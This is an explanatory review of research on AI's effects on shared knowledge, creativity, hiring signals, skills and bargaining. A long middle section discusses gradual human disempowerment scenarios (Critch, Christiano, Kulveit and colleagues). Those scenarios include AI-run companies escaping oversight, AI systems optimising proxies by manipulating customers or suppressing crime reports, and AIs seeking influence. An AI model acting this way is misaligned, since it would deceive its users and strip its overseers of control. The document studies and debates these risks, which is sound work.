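Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. Among questions about the programming language Python, the share that were basic fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 7 per cent three years after it, while the share that were advanced rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Basic questions declined mainly on topics the site already covered thoroughly, where another public answer would have added little.

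If the shares for Python held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions also fell, from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. Han and colleagues conclude that the more complex knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a total that was falling sharply.

This could hurt future AI systems, because current ones learned much of what they know about programming from such sites. KIberblick considers it an open question whether future systems can learn new programming tools from manuals and code alone. AI companies can also pay experts, run code to see whether it works and learn from their users' conversations. But they have no reason to share what they learn in these ways with competitors, so knowledge that used to be public may become private.

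Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a reply from the company's head of community, who reported that 64 per cent of developers in its latest survey visited less often for simple questions, but that developers also described asking harder ones and checking AI answers there. The company has started a separate exchange where AI agents can share solutions with each other, which could rebuild some of the stock of public knowledge. Its owner has reported rising revenue, according to Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?*, so the business can do well while activity on the public forum dwindles. Beginners have also gained, since they can now get a patient answer at any hour without a moderator closing their question.

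### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested how AI affects another shared resource, the variety of what people write. They asked 293 people to each write a story of about eight sentences. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

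Writers who could get five AI ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty than those who worked without AI, and the least creative writers gained most. But stories by writers who could get one AI idea were about 11 per cent more similar to each other than stories written without AI. Each rater read only a few stories, so the similarity mattered little to them, though it might have mattered more to an editor reading all 293.

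Later experiments had mostly similar results. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported on a task in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who had used ChatGPT independently gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". But Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found, in an experiment with more than 800 participants, that people who saw many AI ideas among other people's ideas produced a more varied set of ideas, although the individual ideas were no better. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with an earlier version without this training. Some of the sameness may therefore come from how companies train their models, which they could change.

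Some variety is lost because people unknowingly make choices that don't serve their own goals. The nine toy inventors presumably wanted an original name, and would have asked for another if they had known about the other eight. The rest of the loss falls on other people. A writer who only wants a better story than she could write alone has no reason to drop a good idea that others are also using, even though readers end up with less variety. Readers can at least notice when stories are alike and pay for something different, which gives publishers a reason to look for it.

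### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists face a similar choice when they decide what to study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues compared natural scientists who used AI in their research, from older forms of machine learning to language models, with those who did not. Those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower, and scientists engaged 22 per cent less with each other's work.

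AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so scientists who use it have good reason to choose well-studied topics. A scientist who opens up a new topic creates data and methods that others can use, but gets only part of the credit. This is an externality that better information would not remove. Universities and funding bodies could reduce it by rewarding scientists who explore new topics.

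Hao and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully establish that AI caused the differences. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner and would have published more anyway. A narrowing of 5 per cent is small compared with a threefold increase in papers. If AI raises the total amount of research, science could cover more ground even as it becomes more concentrated. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous. Some AI research has also added to what scientists share. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and anyone can download the predictions.

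### Cover letters that cost nothing to write

An employer has one vacancy and two applicants. The better applicant would do work worth 100, and the weaker one work worth 60. The wage is fixed, and the job is worth 40 to either of them. A convincing letter requires an understanding of the job, so writing one takes time and effort that the better applicant values at 10 and the weaker one at 50.

The better applicant writes a letter and gets hired, while the weaker applicant doesn't write one because it would take more effort than the job is worth. Even if the letter contains no useful facts, the employer learns something from the applicant's willingness to write it. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence developed in 1973.

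Suppose AI lowers the cost to 1 for both. Both now send equally good letters, and the employer has to choose at random.

| | Costly letters | Cheap letters |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the work | 100 | 80 |
| Total cost of the letters | 10 | 2 |
| Value of the work minus the letters | 90 | 78 |
| Better applicant's expected gain | 30 | 19 |
| Weaker applicant's expected gain | 0 | 19 |

The better applicant cannot solve the problem by writing without AI, because the employer could not tell the difference. Nobody in the example is misinformed. Each applicant's use of AI makes the other's letter less informative, and much of the harm falls on the employer.

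Letters that take less time to write do not always make the outcome worse, though. If the weaker applicant's work were worth 90, the employer would get work worth 95 on average, and the total after subtracting the value of the time spent on letters would rise from 90 to 93. The time saved would outweigh the loss from sometimes hiring the weaker applicant.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored the proposals, mainly on how closely each one responded to the particular job. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for responding to the job.

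Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85. Workers who spent longer on a proposal used to produce better ones, but among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored worse. High scores also no longer predicted that a freelancer would complete the job successfully.

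Employers still paid more for workers who wrote good proposals, so the signal had weakened but not disappeared. To estimate the effect of losing it completely, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market before ChatGPT without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, partly because able workers tended to charge more and could no longer use proposals to show their ability. But the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, since employers paid less and workers saved the effort of writing. In this market, losing the signal seems to affect who gets the work more than it affects efficiency.

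Employers can also look for other signals. In the example, an employer would gladly pay 5 per person for a test that reliably identified the better applicant. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which also used data from Freelancer.com, found that employers gave less weight to how well a letter matched the job and more to a worker's past jobs. This helps established workers but makes it harder for newcomers to start. In Galdin and Silbert's data, freelancers who had not yet won a job sent 13 per cent of the applications before ChatGPT and 21 per cent afterwards, which suggests that newcomers are a growing group. Stack Overflow has brought back profiles that give developers a verifiable record of their work, but these too are most useful to developers who already have work to show.

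Help with writing can also make hiring fairer. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that those who got help with the spelling and grammar of their CVs were 8 per cent more likely to find work, and their employers were no less satisfied. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's results, because employers on Freelancer.com had paid for proposals that addressed the job but showed no clear willingness to pay for polish alone. Software that corrects grammar can help a good programmer with poor English without making it harder for employers to see who has thought about the job.

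### A model of skills that fade

A person who relies on AI may also get worse at working without it. *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary theoretical paper from June 2026, treats skill as something that grows with practice and declines with disuse.

In a simplified version, an accountant has a skill of 10. Each year she loses a tenth of her skill and regains up to 1 through practice, so it stays at 10 if she works unaided. She then hands 60 per cent of her thinking to an AI system and produces three times what her skill alone would allow, so her output rises from 10 to 30. But practice now adds only 0.4 a year, so her skill gradually falls towards 4 and her output towards 12. Once her skill has fallen that far, she produces only about 4 in a year when the AI fails. In the long run, her average output is still higher with AI than without it, as long as the AI fails in fewer than one year in four.

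Her choice may be sensible for her, but the paper describes three costs that she leaves out.

- Systemic risk: as more people depend on the same few AI systems, a serious failure becomes more likely and affects many of them at once.
- Checking: other people lose a competent checker of AI output.
- An arms race: her higher output raises the standard by which employers judge her colleagues, who then have to use more AI to keep up.

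The paper proposes a tax on AI use equal to the sum of these costs but does not measure any of them. The arms race is the least convincing of the three. When workers produce more to keep up with each other, their customers usually benefit, and the penalty for falling behind is just an assumption of the model. The loss of competent checkers is a better example of an externality, since their work is a public good.

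Part of the danger in the model comes from individuals misjudging the risk. After every year without a failure, they lower their estimate by a fixed proportion. If they start at 30 per cent and reduce it by a tenth each year, they will put the risk at about 10 per cent after ten years without a failure. Meanwhile, the actual risk rises because their skills fade. The paper includes the caveat that people who understood how the risk arises would not necessarily become so complacent. Published failure rates, or regular practice without AI, could correct this mistake without a tax.

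### When general knowledge runs down

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present another theoretical model, in which a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who has to understand shares and bonds as well as her own tolerance for risk. People usually learn both together, and some of what they learn adds to the general knowledge everyone uses. An AI system that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to learn.

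Suppose the quality of a decision is the product of general knowledge and personal knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With general knowledge at 0.8 and personal knowledge at 0.5, quality is 0.4. AI advice raises personal knowledge to 0.9 and quality to 0.72. But if people stop learning and general knowledge falls to 0.4, quality drops to 0.36, which is worse than before they had AI.

In the full model, general knowledge can disappear if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their own effort. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. The Stone Center summary describes a drastic remedy, in which governments ban AI agents until public knowledge recovers and then permanently limit their accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people know always help in the model and seem much easier to put into practice.

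*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) accepts that the externality is credible but objects that the collapse depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, which is hard to defend now that AI systems have proved new mathematical results. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that each generation in the model lives and learns separately, with no older people to teach the young. These objections make a total collapse less plausible, but they do not rule out a smaller loss of shared knowledge, such as the one on Stack Overflow.

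### Experiments on learning with AI

The evidence on how AI affects people's skills is mixed, and much depends on how they use it. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students with the version that gave hints did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

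Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect in 2026 among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. Those who used AI scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who did not. Among the AI users, those who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who only had it write the code.

AI can also teach people at work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggestions from an AI system. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. When the system went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from it.

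The Turkish students did not realise they had learned less, and their own exam results suffered, so their loss looks like a private mistake that better information or a better-designed tutor could correct. A doctor's loss of skill can hurt patients. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the change, but only 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads might explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, the patients they examined without AI were more likely to have a growth missed, and few of them could have known. A clinic could keep its doctors in practice by requiring them to do some examinations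 without AI. It would have more reason to do so if it had to publish how often they find growths with and without AI.

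## Loss of human influence when every AI system obeys its user

Unlike a clinic whose doctors have kept up their skills, a society that has handed most of its work to AI might be unable to switch it off, even if every system does what its owner asks. Several researchers argue that people could lose most of their influence over the future this way, without any machine rebelling or anyone planning it. Critics reply that AI systems that really served their owners would warn them in time.

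### Companies that nobody can stop

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told an influential story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software learns to do managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies make deals faster than people can follow, and those in mining, construction and robotics begin to supply each other with everything they need. Workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court.

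Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or only keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for their basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, regulators demand detailed reports on what companies are doing, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones either follow or lose importance.

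He calls such a process robust because it continues when someone drops out, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who does which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and anyone might be at the front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member to leave the group. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the idea, wrote in a comment, as tkgilbert, that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than particular firms do. He would look at whether a market has monopolies, unions or regulators that the industry has captured.

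Critch acknowledges that the idea is close to structural risk, but he adds that the process is hard to stop because competition removes whoever slows down. One reviewer of the post doubted that competition is so thorough, since large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may object to automation. The story's ending also needs more explanation. Companies could plausibly become hard to supervise, but it is less clear why they would destroy the air their human owners breathe.

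### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a similar world in the first part of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can use it to learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. A police force might use it to reduce reported crimes, which is easier than reducing crime because the force can also discourage people from reporting. A company might use it to raise profits by manipulating customers. In his scenario, people notice such problems for a while and choose better measures. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people use AI for them too, and then need a way to measure whether those fixes succeed.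 Some states try to slow down, but they fall behind. Many people feel that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and experts disagree about whether things are getting better or worse.

This story is weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim than Critch's, because Christiano describes what happens if researchers fail to make AI pursue what its users intend. A police chief who wanted less crime and got fewer crime reports has an unreliable tool. But if the chief wanted only better statistics, perhaps to keep his job, the tool obeyed him and the public suffered. An obedient system can therefore produce the outcome Christiano describes when its users already care more about the measure than about what it is supposed to measure.

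### How economies, states and cultures stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four others, turns these stories into a general argument. People influence society deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence it because economies, states and cultures can't work without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI removes the need for people, their deliberate influence will weaken too.

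Employers pay people because they need workers, and the economy produces what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work for less, production will increasingly follow the wishes of whoever receives the income instead. This worry is separate from the fall in sales that rival firms cause when they automate, because most people could have little influence over what the economy produces even if sales were excellent.

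The economist Pascual Restrepo formalises this step in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, computers can eventually do all the work that economic growth requires. A worker's wage then approaches the cost of the computing power that could replace her, while the economy grows with the supply of computing power. Suppose 100 workers each earn 20 in an economy that produces 4,000, so labour gets half. If output grows to 400,000 and wages stay at 20, labour's share falls to 0.5 per cent, although no worker has become poorer. The result depends on AI being able to do all the essential work, and the model does not predict when that might happen.

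States also depend on workers, who pay taxes, and on officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses machines for administration and policing can ignore its citizens at less risk. Dafoe says that just as machines needed workers' labour, liberal institutions arguably complemented the technology of the time, in war as well as in business.

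In culture, ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and a custom that badly harms its followers tends to lose followers. AI systems that write articles, recommend videos and act as companions could spread ideas whether or not the people who hold them do well. This is the most speculative of the three cases, because people would still be the audience and could turn away from ideas they disliked.

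When people lose influence in one area, losses elsewhere become harder to correct. Suppose people who have lost their jobs want the government to tax AI companies and share out the money. They can no longer strike. The companies pay for much of the government's budget and can threaten to move abroad. AI systems also write much of the news voters read and advise the ministers who decide. The voters may still win, but their means of influence, which used to support each other, have all become weaker.

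The losses might also be permanent. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. He said that the system would by then be much more powerful than humans, and people would have no other way to get the work done. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI, and the AIs would not want to go back. If all the AIs obeyed their owners, their own wishes would not prevent a return, but the owners might still refuse to give up the income.

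### When competition wears away what people value

In Critch's story, a company that waits for its board falls behind. Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the general case, in which competition puts pressure on anything people value that makes them less competitive. Safety is one example, and he suggests that global economic competition has also weakened privacy, equality and sustainability. If military and economic competition continues without effective rules, the future may favor what competes best over what is good for people.

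The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which minds can be copied and altered. Minds that spend time on play, art and friendship have less left for work and expansion, so those that only work gradually outcompete them. Minds might also replace their own abilities with more efficient modules, one at a time, until a productive civilisation contains nobody who is conscious. Bostrom thought preventing this might require a single world authority, which could be democratic.

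The critic of Dafoe's 2020 essay also doubted his examples of eroded values. Much of the damage to privacy came from governments, which face little direct competition, and from customers who willingly gave up their data for cheaper services. If customers knew what they were giving up and preferred the cheaper service, competition gave them what they wanted. To establish value erosion, one therefore has to show both that something valuable was lost and that people would have kept it if their rivals had done the same.

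### Why the owners would not step in

Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's post that if every AI system serves its owners, a company should still hand its profits to its shareholders, however automated it becomes. An obedient AI chief executive would also tell the board that things were going badly. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. A company that does none of this is not serving its owners, so Christiano concluded that Critch's story shows a failure of alignment.

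Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. At first the AI chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it understands what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. The AI warns that it will serve the directors less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards have no agreement to stop. Better negotiation between companies might help them reach one.

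The meetings matter because small losses can accumulate. Suppose the board loses 0.01 per cent of what it cares about with each decision made without a meeting, and these losses compound. About 90 per cent remains after 1,000 decisions, but only 37 per cent after 10,000. A board that meets after every 1,000 decisions and repairs the damage never loses more than about a tenth. If the errors cancelled each other out instead of accumulating, skipping meetings would be much less risky.

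Much therefore depends on how far the meetings slow a company's growth. If rivals grow by 20 per cent a year and the company grows by 19 per cent, it will be 8 per cent smaller than they are after ten years, which many boards would accept. If it grows by 10 per cent, it will be 58 per cent smaller. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the real disagreement was about the size of this effect. If a small team can check a system in a few days, the system seems only slightly misaligned and competition is the main problem. If checking takes as much effort as building the system did, the problem looks more like a failure of alignment.

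Christiano would not call the system aligned in either case. In his view, an AI that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Critch's story violates the reliability premise by this definition, but by Critch's own definition each system is reliable enough for its board to keep using it, and the aggregation premise fails instead. Neither man needs to assume that the boards are stupid, because Critch's directors foresee the loss but can't prevent it alone, and Christiano doubts that they face such a damaging choice.

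Carl Shulman added that governments would intervene. A few large powers control much of the world economy and even more of its computing industry, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of these powers that they were about to die along with everyone else. Because there are only a few such powers, they could bargain with each other, and they could give up some growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman accepted that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

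Critch was not persuaded. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would lose control of AI this century by competing with each other, until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single system. These were personal estimates, not based on a model. Shulman's reply is a stronger argument against the risk of extinction than against the risk of a slow loss of influence, because leaders have an obvious reason to save their own lives but may be comfortable while their citizens become less important.

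Rohin Shah thought the story needed both failures, so fixing either alignment or coordination would make it much less plausible. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised a similar objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025. He doubted that gradual disempowerment could happen if developers could align each system with its user at little extra cost. He was more worried that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power.

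### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano has also given a reason to think that people who care about more than growth can keep up with those who don't. He calls it the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and an AI with other goals controls 1 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If each group copied whatever the AI did to gain influence, the groups should on average do as well as the AI. People would then end up with 99 per cent of the influence and could decide later how to use it.

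The same reasoning applies to a company or country that cares only about growth. A family that wants its grandchildren to live well can tell its AI to invest just as ruthlessly, then spend the proceeds on the grandchildren. It falls behind only by what it spends in the meantime, and Christiano thinks this happens very slowly.

Suppose investors around the world reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, while one family reinvests 95 per cent and earns the same return. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the family's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so its share of the world's wealth has fallen by about a third. (Christiano's rough estimate was a half.) A family that spent half its income would be about 100 times richer but have only about 1 per cent of its original share. Whether that counts as disempowerment depends on whether people need a large share of the world's wealth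 to be secure, or only enough to live well under laws that protect them.

Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The first, and in his view the most important, is a failure of alignment, since people can't copy a strategy that depends on AI they can't control. Some of the others apply even when AI is obedient.

- Institutions that pursue simple, short-term measures may be easier to build than ones that pursue what people care about.
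- A minority can threaten to destroy something unless it gets more than its share, and a majority that values the thing can't credibly make the same threat.
- People spend resources on the present. If the AI devotes everything to future influence and people devote only a tenth, its share of the influence rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Wei Dai objected that people may not know what they want in the long run, or may give bad orders. An AI that respects their mistakes will then compete poorly against one that has no human user to obey. Christiano replied that people need only ask for flexible influence, meaning resources they still control, and can leave the details to the AI. A majority can also forbid a dangerous strategy instead of copying it.

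The argument works better for humanity as a whole than for most individuals. A person can copy an investor's strategy only if she has something to invest. Someone whose only valuable resource is her labour loses that stake when AI makes her labour cheap, even if the AI serves its owners faithfully. The owners could foresee this result and still have no selfish reason to prevent it.

### Ownership and votes

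People could keep their influence without working if they owned shares in the companies that replaced them, but ownership is currently too unequal for this to protect everyone. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 10 per cent of US households own nearly 90 per cent of household-held shares, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if machines fully replace labour, inequality between owners will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily, probably through international cooperation.

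Votes are a better protection, because everyone has one. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare. This shows a group can keep its influence after employers stop needing it. The comparison is imperfect, because retired people live among workers who fund their pensions through taxes and expect to retire too. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when hardly any of them work.

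Countries that depend on oil revenue provide the closest evidence, since their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine drew the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), arguing that states and companies with income from AI would have less reason to invest in people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally lead to dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

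Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982, which shows that voters can win a share of income that takes little of their labour to produce. In 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could still vote and kept arguing over the dividend at elections, but they had no guaranteed claim to it.

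This evidence suggests that political institutions matter more than *Gradual Disempowerment* might suggest, especially if they are strong before the new income arrives. It doesn't settle the question for AI, because oil companies and oil states still need people as soldiers, officials and engineers, while AI might replace those people as well. AI could also write a government's policies and its newspapers, which oil can't do.

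### What people have measured so far

The argument that people will lose influence in this way is mostly theoretical. Critch and Christiano described hypothetical scenarios, Kulveit and colleagues argued step by step, and Restrepo's model covers only wages and output. No study has shown people losing control of an economy or a state because obedient AI replaced them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides one of the few direct measurements, and it covers individuals. Researchers including two of Kulveit's co-authors used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for cases in which the chatbot might distort a person's beliefs or values, or act in the person's place in ways that did not reflect those values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential for this. The rate was higher for personal matters such as relationships, and it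 rose over time. Users also tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others, so a company that used ratings to guide changes to its product could make the problem worse.

The study shows that some people let a chatbot make personal judgements for them and like the result. It covers one company's product and measured the potential for harm, not what happened to the users. It also offers little evidence on whether institutions will stop needing people. A country could stay firmly democratic even if many of its citizens asked a chatbot what to say to their partners, and people who think entirely for themselves could still have no influence over a government that doesn't depend on them.

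Anthropic has also tracked how often people hand Claude a whole task instead of collaborating with it. The share of such conversations rose from 27 to 39 per cent over roughly the first eight months of 2025, then fell somewhat later in the year. Even a steady rise would not show that people were losing control, because people can delegate a task and still be in charge of it, as managers routinely do.

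Labour's share of income is the obvious measure to watch, but it is hard to interpret. In the United States it began a long decline around 2000, well before companies had the AI systems that these writers worry about. A further fall would support the first step of the argument but would not show whether the later steps are right. Rising incomes would be weak evidence for either side, since people also get richer at first in Critch's and Christiano's stories.

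Better evidence would come from cases where people try to change something. The theory would gain support if governments became less responsive to workers after raising less money from them, even in countries with strong democratic institutions, or if companies that restored human supervision regularly lost their markets to companies that had not. It would lose support if heavily automated countries kept fair elections and good public services for people with no work and no shares. Evidence that owners could supervise AI-run companies cheaply would support Christiano's view. Boards could start collecting this evidence now by ordering an automated department to change course against its own recommendation and recording how long the change takes and how much it costs.

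## Whether AI can help its users cooperate

If AI made negotiation easier, the boards in Critch's story might agree to go back to supervising their AI chief executives. Someone who thinks that safe tools and rational use are enough can make the same argument about most of the problems discussed so far. They would argue that rational users will also use AI to find deals, negotiate them and check that the other side keeps its word, so better tools will solve the problems that AI tools cause.

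### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who cause a harm and people who suffer it can often settle the matter between themselves. Other economists later condensed his argument into the Coase theorem. Under the theorem, the parties will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the right at the start, if rights are clear, bargaining costs nothing, each side knows what is at stake for the other, and courts enforce every deal.

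Suppose all the harm from the firm's automated sales messages, which earn it 4 and do 7 worth of harm, falls on one person, Rosa. If the firm has a right to send them, Rosa can pay it 5 to stop, which leaves the firm better off by 1 and Rosa by 2. If Rosa has a right to be left alone, the firm would have to pay her at least 7 for permission, which is more than the 4 it would gain. The messages stop in both cases, but Rosa still cares who holds the right, because she has to pay the firm 5 if it does.

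Bargaining in practice takes time, effort and money, and Coase thought this explained why many worthwhile deals never happen. If AI removes most of this burden, more of those deals should happen.

### A harm that a thousand people share

A noisy data centre costs each of its 1,000 neighbours 10, and soundproofing it would cost 4,000. Stopping the noise is worth 10,000 to them in total, so if every neighbour paid 4, each would gain 6. But a neighbour who pays nothing while the others raise the money gains 10, and if the others don't raise it, her 4 achieves nothing. Paying benefits her only if her own contribution determines whether the soundproofing is funded, and among 1,000 people it almost never does. This would be true even if talking to all of them were free.

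AI agents could offer the neighbours a better contract, in which each promises to pay 4 only if all 1,000 sign. A single refusal would cancel the contract, so each neighbour does better by signing. Finding and persuading 1,000 people has usually been too much trouble, but AI could make it easy.

The contract also gives everyone a veto. If each neighbour has a one in 1,000 chance of refusing or failing to reply, the chance that all of them sign is only 37 per cent. A neighbour who is hard of hearing has no reason to sign, and one who isn't can pretend to be, or can ask the others to pay for her signature. If the contract instead takes effect once 500 neighbours sign, and each signer pays 8, the signers gain 2 and everyone else gains 10, so each neighbour would prefer that 500 others sign.

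### When two people keep secrets

Bargains can fail between just two people. Ivan owns a dataset that is worth 40 to him and 50 to Mei, so a sale at 45 would benefit them both. But neither knows the other's figure, which could be anything from 0 to 100. Each may misstate their own figure in the hope of a better price, so Ivan may claim the dataset is worth 60 to him and Mei may claim it is worth 30 to her. If both insist, there is no sale.

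Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can avoid every failure of this kind. Their theorem applies when both sides are free to walk away, nobody else subsidises the deal, and neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making. If all figures from 0 to 100 are equally likely, even the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's figure is at least 25 above the seller's. It misses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so only 16 per cent of the total gain is lost.

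Faster negotiation doesn't remove this problem, and a loyal AI agent will bluff for its user just as the user would. The theorem would not apply if agents could prove their users' true figures to each other, but Mei has little reason to let her agent prove that she would pay 50.

In an ordinary market, the losses from bluffing shrink quickly as more buyers and sellers join, because one person's bluff then hardly moves the price. But when people bargain over a shared harm, a larger group makes agreement harder. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone affected has a veto and private information, the chance of a worthwhile agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows.

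### Agents that bargain for their users

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for AI bargaining. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains with other people's agents all day. If your child has asthma, your agent quotes a high price for letting a diesel lorry use your street. The lorry's agent either pays you and your neighbours or sends the lorry by another route. In an emergency, such as when a woman in labour is on her way to hospital, everyone's agents immediately drop their prices.

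Krier recognises that vetoes could block a deal when a developer needs the consent of a whole neighbourhood. He suggests that each homeowner privately enter the lowest payment they would accept. Software then makes the developer a single offer that pays every homeowner the same price. He argues that homeowners do best to answer honestly, because an inflated figure might prevent the deal and wouldn't raise their own payment.

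If all the homeowners must agree, some can gain by lying about the price they would accept. Suppose three homeowners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and a developer would pay up to 150 in total. The common price has to be 30, so the developer pays 90. If the third homeowner claims to need 45, the developer still accepts, paying 135, and she gets 15 more than by being honest. A majority vote would remove her veto, but some people might then have to accept a building they had not agreed to.

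Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim, and making groups that block a project pay for other people's losses. These measures could discourage inflated claims. But a homeowner who plans to hold out won't volunteer for either, so someone needs the power to impose them.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious. They agree that AI agents could make it much cheaper to search, negotiate and enforce contracts. An agent doesn't get tired, so it could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. But sellers may respond with more confusing prices, and a shopping platform's own agent may steer customers towards choices that benefit the platform. They conclude that adopting agents can be rational for each person and still leave everyone with a poor result, and they leave the net effect open. Obadia (2026), in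 a programme thesis for the British research-funding agency ARIA, is more confident and writes that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of coordination.

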